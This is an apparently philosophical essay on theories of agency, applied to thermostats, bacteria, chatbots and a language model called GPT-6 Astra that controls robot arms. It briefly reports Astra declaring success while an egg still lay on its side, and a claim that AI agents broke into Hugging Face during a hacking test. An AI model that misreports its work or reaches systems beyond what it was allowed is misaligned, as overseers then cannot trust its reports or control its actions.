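Frankfurt's own difficulty is explaining whose guidance counts. He calls behaviour purposive if it adjusts to make up for forces that would otherwise interfere with it. The pupil of an eye behaves this way when it widens in fading light. According to the commentator Carter, Frankfurt denies that this is an action because a mechanism in the body, not the person, guides the pupil. Frankfurt then has to explain why some mechanisms in a body count as the person's guidance and others don't. He can't say that the person's mechanisms are the ones that produce her actions, because action is what he is trying to define.

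Di Nucci avoids a related circularity by treating guidance as an ability to intervene that someone can have without using it. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, still finds the existing versions of the theory problematic. It favours developing Frankfurt's claim that actions are intrinsically different from mere movements, and holds that Anscombe's approach does this better.

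### Pursuing a goal

Another group of accounts starts from observable behaviour. Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of understanding a system, which Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. We could predict a chess program's next move from its electronics (the physical stance), from what its makers built it to do (the design stance), or from the beliefs and desires we attribute to it (the intentional stance). For example, if we treat the program as wanting to win and believing that its queen is in danger, we would expect it to move the queen. In practice, a player facing the program can use only the intentional stance. For Dennett, roughly, a system is an agent if treating it as one is useful for predicting what it does.

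This account is attractive because nobody has to find a desire inside the machine, but it makes goals too easy to attribute. As Abel and colleagues point out, we could say that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock.

A mathematical version of this problem arises in machine learning when researchers try to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. They look for a reward function, a score for each situation, that the behaviour maximises. If the score is zero in every situation, all behaviours earn the same total, so this reward function fits anything a system could do without explaining it. Dennett can exclude the rock because its supposed goal adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. But usefulness depends on who is predicting. A thermostat's "goal" may be useful to its owner but not to an engineer who has the wiring diagram.

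Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, replace usefulness with a causal test. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. Suppose a rat presses the left of two levers because that one delivers food. If an experimenter swaps what the levers do, the rat will soon press the right one. A rock would roll the same way whatever its rolling led to. If π<sub>*e*</sub> is the policy that a system has when its actions have effects *e*, the test asks whether there is some other set of effects *e*′ for which

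π<sub>*e*′</sub> ≠ π<sub>*e*</sub>.

The researchers also derive a procedure for finding agents in experimental data.

This test requires more than correcting for disturbances. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 °C can correct for an open window. But if an electrician connects it to a cooling unit by mistake, it will turn the unit on below 19 °C and keep making the room colder. The thermostat by itself therefore fails the test. Its designers would have reversed the rule if they had known about the cooling unit, so the thermostat passes if the test also covers the design process. A trained network with fixed weights raises the same difficulty, because a different world might have led to different training and a different network. It is unclear whether the network adapts or only its developers do.

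Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that whether a network is an agent depends on how it was trained. Networks that learn from correct answers (supervised learning) and networks that learn by trial and error from rewards (reinforcement learning) both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs, so both are agents under an older test by the philosopher Fred Dretske. Butlin thinks only those trained by reinforcement learning qualify, because they learn to use the effects of one output on later inputs.

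A network that labels photographs has no use for this, since its label for one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. In reinforcement learning, the quantity to maximise is usually a sum over time,

*r*<sub>1</sub> + *γr*<sub>2</sub> + *γ*²*r*<sub>3</sub> + …,

where each *r* is a reward and *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With *γ* = 0.9, a move that earns nothing now and 5 points on the next turn is worth 4.5, so the network learns to prefer it to a move that earns 1 point immediately and nothing afterwards. It has learned to do one thing for the sake of another. Butlin (2023) goes further and argues that systems which also use a model of their surroundings to search ahead can, in a reasonable sense, act for reasons.

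A test based on training has the drawback that it can classify two systems differently even if they behave identically. Suppose engineers train one network by reinforcement learning, then train a second to copy its moves until their behavior is indistinguishable. By Butlin's criterion, the original is an agent and the copy apparently isn't. The criterion therefore makes agency depend on a system's past. This has a precedent in biology, since biologists often say that a heart is for pumping blood because of how hearts evolved.

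### Having something at stake

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde argue that a genuine agent has norms of its own. A thermostat does not, because its target temperature matters only to the people in the room. The three authors require an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings, be a source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by norms. From these conditions, they define an agent as a self-maintaining organization that helps to sustain itself by adjusting its exchanges with its environment.

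A bacterium illustrates the conditions. It produces the membrane that separates it from the water. It uses its own energy to swim, but it isn't the source of its movement when a current carries it along. It falls apart if it fails to find food, so its swimming can go well or badly for the bacterium itself, without anyone assigning it a goal. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that even very simple protocells, which have only some features of living cells, can be genuine agents. They also say that the conditions don't restrict agency to living organisms, so a machine could qualify in principle.

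The cases that the reasons account explains best are the hardest for this account to explain. A hunger striker and a parent who runs into a burning house both act for reasons, but neither action helps to sustain the person's own body. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran traces agency in stages from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, which leaves room for norms other than staying alive. But the more the later norms differ from survival, the less the bacterium helps to explain them.

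One can also doubt that self-maintenance is so important. A warehouse robot that learned to recharge itself and order its own spare parts would come closer to meeting the definition, but it would pack boxes just as it did before.

### A thermostat, a bacterium and a chatbot

The differences are easiest to see when each definition meets the same three cases.

| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chatbot |
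|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons (Davidson) | No. It has no desires or beliefs. | Almost certainly not, for the same reason. | Only if it has states that work like desires and beliefs, and these cause what it writes. |
| Guidance (Frankfurt) | No. It corrects the temperature in the way a pupil adjusts to light. | Perhaps, if it controls its swimming as a spider controls its legs. | Unclear. It can correct itself halfway through an answer, but so can a mechanism that is nobody's guidance. |
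| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Barely. Its wiring predicts it just as well. | To some extent. "It is looking for food" roughly predicts its path. | Yes. Treating it as trying to answer the question is the practical way to predict it. |
| Causal test (Kenton and colleagues) | No, unless the test includes its design. | In part. It might keep swimming towards a sugar that no longer fed it, though evolution could change its descendants. | Often. If a user explains that a tool now works differently, it can change how it uses the tool. |
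| Living system (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No. Its owner sets the norm. | Yes. | No. A company keeps its servers running, and its answers don't have to sustain it. |

The bacterium is a model case of an agent under the living-system account, which excludes the chatbot. The chatbot qualifies most easily under Dennett's account. Chatbots also readily answer Anscombe's question about why they wrote something, but their answers are weak evidence that they act for reasons. Davidson noted that people can be wrong about their own reasons. A man who poisons Charles may believe he is sparing him pain when he really wants him out of the way. A chatbot has learned from many human explanations, so it could give a plausible reason whatever had caused its answer. To apply Davidson's account, researchers would need evidence that the state the chatbot describes exists and had the effect the chatbot claims.

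By Butlin's criterion, a finished chatbot might be an agent even though the same network was not one before the reinforcement learning. Developers first train the network to predict text, which is closer to supervised learning, and then usually train it further by reinforcement learning.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency, partly because they work within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives. That description fits a thermostat well but a chatbot less well, because a user can ask a chatbot in ordinary words to do something nobody programmed as its objective, such as correcting a particular spreadsheet.

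A better argument for the same conclusion is that the goal still came from someone else. But a cook also takes orders, and we don't doubt that she is an agent. She has her own reasons for following them, such as wanting to keep her job. Davidson's account and the living-system account both raise, in different terms, the question of whether a chatbot has anything comparable.

### Whether agency depends on the description

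Abel and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think some of these disputes can't be settled until someone makes further choices. They adapt four conditions from Barandiaran and colleagues, under which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. Abel and colleagues argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

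The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is the simplest example. The physicist Niels Bohr described how a stick in a person's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. In a learning program, the agent could be the whole network or just its last few layers. Whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on which variables the observer includes in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own test.

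Goals depend on what the observer counts as meaningful. Even a broken thermostat that always chooses 20 °C could have the goal of choosing 20 °C. A working thermostat adapts in the sense that its output changes with the temperature, but its rule never changes, so in another sense it always does the same thing.

If this is right, asking whether a thermostat is an agent is like asking how fast a train passenger is moving. The answer depends on whether the speed is measured relative to the train or to the ground. Everyone who uses the same frame should get the same result, so speed isn't a matter of opinion. Agency could be similar, provided there are good grounds for preferring some frames to others. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary but suggest that researchers might prefer frames with more power to predict or explain, which would be a formal version of Dennett's view. They leave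 the exact definition of a frame and a proof of their claim to later work.

Barandiaran and colleagues' definition suggests a possible objection to frame-dependence. A bacterium makes its own membrane, so it has at least one boundary before any observer draws one. Abel and colleagues could reply that an observer still has to decide that self-made boundaries are the ones that matter. That is true, but it's a much smaller choice than deciding whether the heater is part of the thermostat. The case for frame-dependence therefore seems stronger for machines, whose parts people assembled for their own purposes, than for organisms.

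### Degrees of agency

A yes-or-no answer to whether something is an agent also hides large differences. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model, which makes it difficult to say what simpler kinds of agency consist of. For example, comparing a spider with a human mostly identifies what the spider lacks.

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes describing each system by a profile with five dimensions: how goal-directed it is, how autonomous it is, how directly it can affect the world, how well it can plan for the long term, and how far it can act for reasons. A thermostat directly affects a room's temperature but doesn't plan at all, while a chatbot without tools can write a plan for a whole year but affects the world only through the people who read it, so neither simply has more agency than the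 other.

*Agency from a causal perspective* lists eight dimensions of agency, including how many options a system has, how much influence its choices have and how quickly it adapts. The essay also mentions satellite navigation, which is somewhat goal-directed but shows no drive to preserve itself. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, also recommends describing agency along several dimensions instead of looking for one correct definition.

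Profiles make comparisons easier, but they don't settle which account is right. Dung's five dimensions don't include whether a system has its own norms, so someone who agrees with Barandiaran and colleagues would say the list omits what matters most. To place a chatbot on the dimension of acting for reasons, researchers still need to know whether its reasons cause what it does. A profile is most informative about a change to a single system. If engineers connect a chatbot to a robot arm, its direct effect on the world increases at once, while its ability to plan may stay the same.

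## What physical action shows about agency

Connecting a language model to a robot arm gives researchers more to test when they ask whether the model is an agent, though it doesn't settle the question. Suppose an arm is told to pick up a cup, and one of three controllers runs it. A factory program moves the gripper to stored coordinates, closes the fingers and lifts. A trained vision-language-action model (VLA) turns each new set of camera images into the next short stretch of movement. A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra, controlling the arm directly, chooses one target at a time and writes a note with each. If nothing goes wrong, all three lift the cup, and a video might not show which one was running the arm.

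The table applies the four kinds of account to these controllers. It uses the causal test from Kenton and colleagues to represent the accounts based on pursuing a goal.

| Account | Factory program | Trained VLA | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for reasons | No | Probably not | Possibly, if the reasons it writes down cause its commands |
| Guiding a movement | No | Partly | Partly, between one command and the next |
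| Pursuing a goal (causal test) | No | Not after its training ends | Probably, within a single trial |
| Having something at stake | No | No | No |

The factory program is the easiest to judge. If the cup is heavier than expected, the motors push harder until the joints reach the stored angles. But the pupil of an eye adjusts to light in much the same way, and the program doesn't respond to where the cup is. If someone moves the cup 10 cm, the fingers still close where it used to be. The reasons for the movement belong to the engineer who wrote the program.

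If someone moves the cup that a VLA is reaching for, the VLA adjusts its reach, because the next images show the cup in its new place. This is the kind of adjustment Frankfurt had in mind, except that it pauses briefly while the arm finishes a chunk of movement. It is harder to say whether a VLA acts for reasons. According to the course notes Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, the standard view is that an action is an event with an appropriate causal relation to an intention. π0.5 has something like an intention, since it writes a subtask such as "pick up the cup" and then generates movements from those words. But Davidson holds that acting for a reason requires a desire and a belief, and nobody has shown that π0.5 represents why anyone would want the cup.

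Astra writes a note explaining each command. In one of Zhang and colleagues' trials, it wrote that the gripper had closed against a pair of scissors rather than shutting fully, and that it would lift them a few millimetres to confirm they were secure. This has the form of a reason in Davidson's sense, with an aim and a belief about how to achieve it. Davidson also requires the reason to cause the movement, which the note alone can't show. The template for each command puts the target coordinates before the note, so Astra may have written the explanation after choosing the coordinates.

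Researchers could test whether the model's notes affect its commands by replacing an earlier note in its input with a false one, keeping the images the same, and seeing whether the next command changed. If it never did, the notes would look more like commentary on the commands than reasons for them. Zhang and colleagues didn't run this experiment.

None of the three controllers has anything at stake. If the cup breaks, the owner bears the loss, and the controller starts the next trial as before.

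### Saying that the job is done

A language model can finish a poem just by producing words, but when it controls a robot arm, it hasn't lifted a cup until the cup leaves the table. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* describes a simulated task in which a robot with five-fingered hands had to stand an egg upright. In one case Astra declared success while the egg lay on its side, but full credit required a stable release in the right position. Astra averaged 12 out of 100 on this task by itself and 38 when combined with a learned policy.

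In Anscombe's *Intention*, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list wouldn't correct it. If the detective writes "butter" for the margarine, the mistake is in the record. Only something with an aim can make the shopper's kind of mistake, though any observer can make the detective's. Astra made both with the egg.

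Zhang and colleagues' software let the model move the arms or give up, but only the simulator could declare success. The Joint Research Team reports in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* that Astra often struggles to verify physical success, identify which condition is still unmet and find the cause of a failure. Only one of the 33 trials that Zhang and colleagues kept from their halted tests on real robots was a full success, but the sample is too selective to give a fair success rate.

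A model's mistaken report of what it did doesn't count against its agency, since people also leave the house wrongly believing they turned off the stove. But such mistakes make the model's reports weak evidence of what happened.

### Moving the cup and reversing the controls

Researchers can test guidance by moving the cup during a movement and checking whether the next command follows it. The VLA and the general-purpose model should both pass, but a simple tracking program would too, so passing doesn't prove much. A harder test would be to change what a command does. Research on animal behaviour uses a similar idea. The course notes quote a definition of an instrumental action as one "controlled by the contingency between" the action and its outcome.

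Zhang and colleagues interfered with Astra's camera input as well as displacing its movements and reversing its axes. When they mirrored the camera images left to right, Astra succeeded in six of eight trials. It also succeeded in six without the main camera, but in only three with just one wrist camera.

The trial with the scissors is the most informative, because the researchers had reversed the signs of the coordinates. With its fourth command, Astra moved the gripper towards scissors that it thought were ahead. The wrist camera then showed the near edge of the table. In its fifth note, Astra wrote that its estimate of forward and back "was reversed", and it asked to go back across the table. One coordinate of the target changed from 0.38 to 0.02 metres, which is consistent with the note. The software rejected this target as out of reach, but Astra made further corrections and lifted the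 scissors with its nineteenth command. With the same reversal but a different arrangement of objects, it failed after 22 commands.

Astra's commands clearly changed after it saw an unexpected result, but Zhang and colleagues are careful about what else they conclude. They selected the traces they describe, and Astra had already solved all eight trials without interference. Astra also had a hint about the reversal, because the tool's description gave the permitted heights as −1.565 to −0.7 metres instead of the usual 0.7 to 1.565. Nobody removed the earlier commands from Astra's input to see whether it needed them. Most importantly, no trained policy faced the same interference, so the traces can't show that a VLA would have failed. Astra's notes also make its recovery easier to notice than that of a policy that writes none.

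### A mirrored-axis test

Kenton and colleagues illustrate their definition of an agent with a mouse on ice. The mouse chooses left or right, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes, so that the mouse goes the way it chose only a quarter of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. Reversing an axis does the same thing to a robot arm, except that the arm always goes the wrong way.

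Suppose the cup is 10 cm to the right of the gripper, and the controller always asks to cover half of the remaining distance. With normal controls, the distance falls to 5, 2.5 and 1.25 cm. If the software reverses left and right, a controller that uses only the current image still asks to go right, and the gripper goes left. The distance grows to 15, 22.5 and 33.75 cm. After *n* commands it is

*d*<sub>*n*</sub> = (1 − *gk*)<sup>*n*</sup> *d*<sub>0</sub>,

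where *k* is the share of the distance requested (here 0.5) and *g* is 1 for normal controls and −1 for reversed ones. The controller responds to every new image, and this makes the error worse. A controller that remembers its last command can do better. It asked for 5 cm to the right and saw the gripper go 5 cm to the left, so it can work out that *g* is −1 and reverse its next command, which brings the distance down from 15 cm to 7.5.

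A VLA that uses only current images should therefore pass the test with the moved cup and fail this one. Zha and colleagues found that public VLAs fail completely on slightly unfamiliar robots, which is consistent with this prediction. But the prediction wouldn't apply to all trained policies, because some recent ones are designed to adapt using a record of their own movements.

A fair experiment would compare π0.5, Astra and a short handwritten program on arrangements chosen without regard to which ones Astra can solve. Halfway through some of the trials, the software would reverse left and right. In half of those trials, it would also delete the earlier commands, results and notes from Astra's input. The controllers would ask for shifts instead of absolute positions, because a limit of 20 cm per shift is the same in both directions and the tool's description therefore wouldn't reveal the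 reversal. The researchers would count how many commands go the wrong way after the reversal, and would ignore the notes because only Astra writes them.

The test includes the handwritten program because comparing the requested movement with the actual one takes very little code. If this program recovers as quickly as Astra, either the test is easy to pass or some very simple programs are agents. Kenton and colleagues could accept that some very simple programs are agents, since they say that even a simple policy may adapt. A harder version of the test could rotate the axes by 30 degrees or send each arm the other's commands, changes the program wasn't written to handle.

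### What does the adapting

If Astra passed, it would still be unclear what had adapted, because its weights don't change during a trial. Kenton and colleagues generally count the training process as the agent, not the frozen policy it produces. This view fits the VLA, which engineers would probably have to retrain to handle reversed controls. It fits Astra less well, because Astra's commands changed between the fourth and fifth calls without any training.

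The model's input had changed by then, since it included the earlier commands and their results. The rule that leads from the whole input to the next command stayed the same throughout the trial, but the rule that leads from the current camera images to the next command changed. Whether Astra had a new policy depends on which of these rules we call its policy. Abel and colleagues would expect this, since they think agency depends on how an observer describes the system.

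The rule that maps camera images to commands is more useful to someone standing near the arm, because it predicts what the arm will do about the cup in front of it. On that description, the running trial adapts, meaning the network together with its record of what has happened. The training explains how the network can use such a record. By the causal test, then, the agent in the scissors trial existed for 19 calls. The software carries no memory between trials, so Astra would have had to discover the reversal again in the next one.

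### Who picks up the cup

In hybrid control, a learned policy makes most of the movements while Astra reviews them. Suppose π0.5 reaches for the cup, Astra approves every proposal, and the arm lifts the cup. Frankfurt's example of a coasting driver suggests that Astra guided the arm without moving it, as long as Astra could have intervened "more or less effectively" (Frankfurt, quoted in Carter).

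One of the tests with five-fingered hands is close to pure coasting. When the task was to retrieve a toy, the policy scored 100 out of 100 both by itself and with Astra reviewing its movements. Astra could not improve the score, but on Frankfurt's account it could still count as guiding the hand.

Astra seems to have had more control over where the hand went than over how the fingers gripped. In some trials it redirected a wrist towards an object that had moved. But when an object fell into an unfamiliar position and the policy proposed no useful movement, Astra sometimes failed to find a secure grasp. If the system used up its allowance of reviews or tokens, the policy continued alone, and Astra no longer guided the hand even if the fingers moved exactly as they would have with its approval.

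There may be no single answer to who picks up the cup. Astra is the better answer if we want to know why the arm took the red cup rather than the blue one, and the policy is the better answer if we want to know how the fingers closed. Davidson allows one event to have several descriptions, so both can be right. Frankfurt's condition may include too many candidates. In the Joint Research Team's trials on real robots, an operator held an emergency stop throughout, and so was prepared and able to intervene, although only by stopping the arm. Guidance describes well how such a system shares control, but it doesn't by itself settle whose action the movement is.

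Zhang and colleagues also gave Astra a task in which it designed a movement but didn't guide it as it happened. Astra wrote a program to play the piano with two simulated hands and revised it by trial and error. After 33 attempts, the program scored 0.902 on "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", where 1 is a perfect score and both wrong and missing notes lower it. The finished program sends 45 joint commands every 0.05 seconds without calling the model, so Astra is in the position of the engineer who wrote the factory program. When the researchers raised the tune by two semitones, the same program, with no correction from Astra, scored only 0.683.

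### Whether an agent needs a body

None of this shows that an agent needs an arm. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Software agents also get feedback, and others can check their claims, for example by seeing whether a program passes its tests. Researchers could run a version of the mirrored-axis test without a robot by swapping the effects of two software commands. An arm is convenient because its movements are easy to measure and researchers can change their effects one at a time.

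A body might still matter if thinking depended on it. If a system can't think without ever having had senses, then a text-only chatbot has no beliefs and so can't act for reasons. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues that a system could think without ever having had senses. He imagines one that judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. He thinks such a system is possible unless something in the nature of thought rules it out, and he considers several theories that would, including that sensory experience is part of every concept and that all thinking involves the body. He finds it plausible that some thinking depends on the senses or the body in these ways, but much less plausible that all of it does. The concept of red, for example, may require vision, but the concept of two doesn't seem to.

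Chalmers doesn't claim that language models think, and he describes his arguments as far from conclusive. He also accepts that a thinker without a body might not fully grasp concepts such as walking and dancing, and couldn't fully know how to ride a bicycle. His argument allows for a bodiless agent that judges and decides, but not for one with physical skill. The small model that Pikus and colleagues tested fits this quite well, because it could identify what nearly every task required but moved badly until they trained it. Chalmers also doubts that the gap between knowing what to do and knowing how to do it is very large, since brief training can adapt what a text model has learned to controlling a body. The small model's rapid improvement supports his view, although it had learned from pictures as well as text.

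Giving a language model a robot arm may not connect its words to things in the world. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) mentions doubts about systems such as SayCan, in which the robot uses a separate model that has learned only from text. Those doubts may not apply to systems such as RT-2, which learned to produce movements themselves. Astra is in between, because it chooses the movements but may never have learned from robot data.

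Defenders of the living-system account think a body matters for agency, but they mean a living body rather than a robot arm. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) conclude that language models neither sustain themselves nor generate their own norms, and are only partly the source of their actions. They accept that memory, planning and tools bring a model closer to being the source of its actions. An arm presumably does the same, but a factory built the arm, and neither the arm nor the model depends for its continued existence on the cup the arm picks up.

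Part of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is that a language model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it. The scissors trial seems to contradict this, because Astra corrected its estimate without anyone pointing out the mistake. They could reply that the software prompted Astra by sending it new images and the size of the positioning error after every movement. This is true, but people also need to see or feel a missed grasp before they can correct it.

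In the paper's account, norms don't have to come from metabolism. A self-sustaining network of habits could also provide them. Its example is a philosopher who works hard to write a paper correctly because being a philosopher is part of her identity. A robot might qualify if it developed habits through practice and acted to preserve them. In present systems, though, engineers decide which attempts count as good, and the weights usually stay fixed while the robot works.

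*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) has a similar requirement, which it calls precariousness. A system is precarious if it has to regulate the conditions it needs to stay organised, intact or capable. The paper classifies robots built for tasks as embodied but not precarious, though it claims that a few artificial systems already are precarious. One of the Joint Research Team's trials came close to precariousness when a robot hand heated up to a limit that Astra had chosen. But the limit protected the laboratory's equipment, and Astra would have kept running if the hand had burned out.

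### Whose goal it is

Kenton and colleagues' method can also separate what a system pursues for its own sake from what it pursues as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Researchers could run a similar test with the cup by telling Astra that the person who asked for it no longer wants it, and then reversing the controls. If Astra stopped correcting its movements, it had probably been lifting the cup to fulfil the request. If it kept correcting them until the cup was in the air, lifting the cup would seem to have become a goal in itself, at least for that trial.

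This would help to show what Astra was pursuing, but not whether the goal was its own. The request came from a user, and Astra's tendency to follow requests came from its training. But a cook's orders come from outside too, so an outside source doesn't by itself show that the goal wasn't Astra's own. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* suggests that whether a system without intrinsic goals counts as an agent depends mostly on how demanding a notion of agency we choose.

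We will still have to make that choice when robots improve. Researchers can use a robot arm to test whether a controller responds to what its cameras show, whether it changes its commands when their effects change, and whether the egg is really standing up. A controller could pass all these tests without caring whether anyone got their cup.
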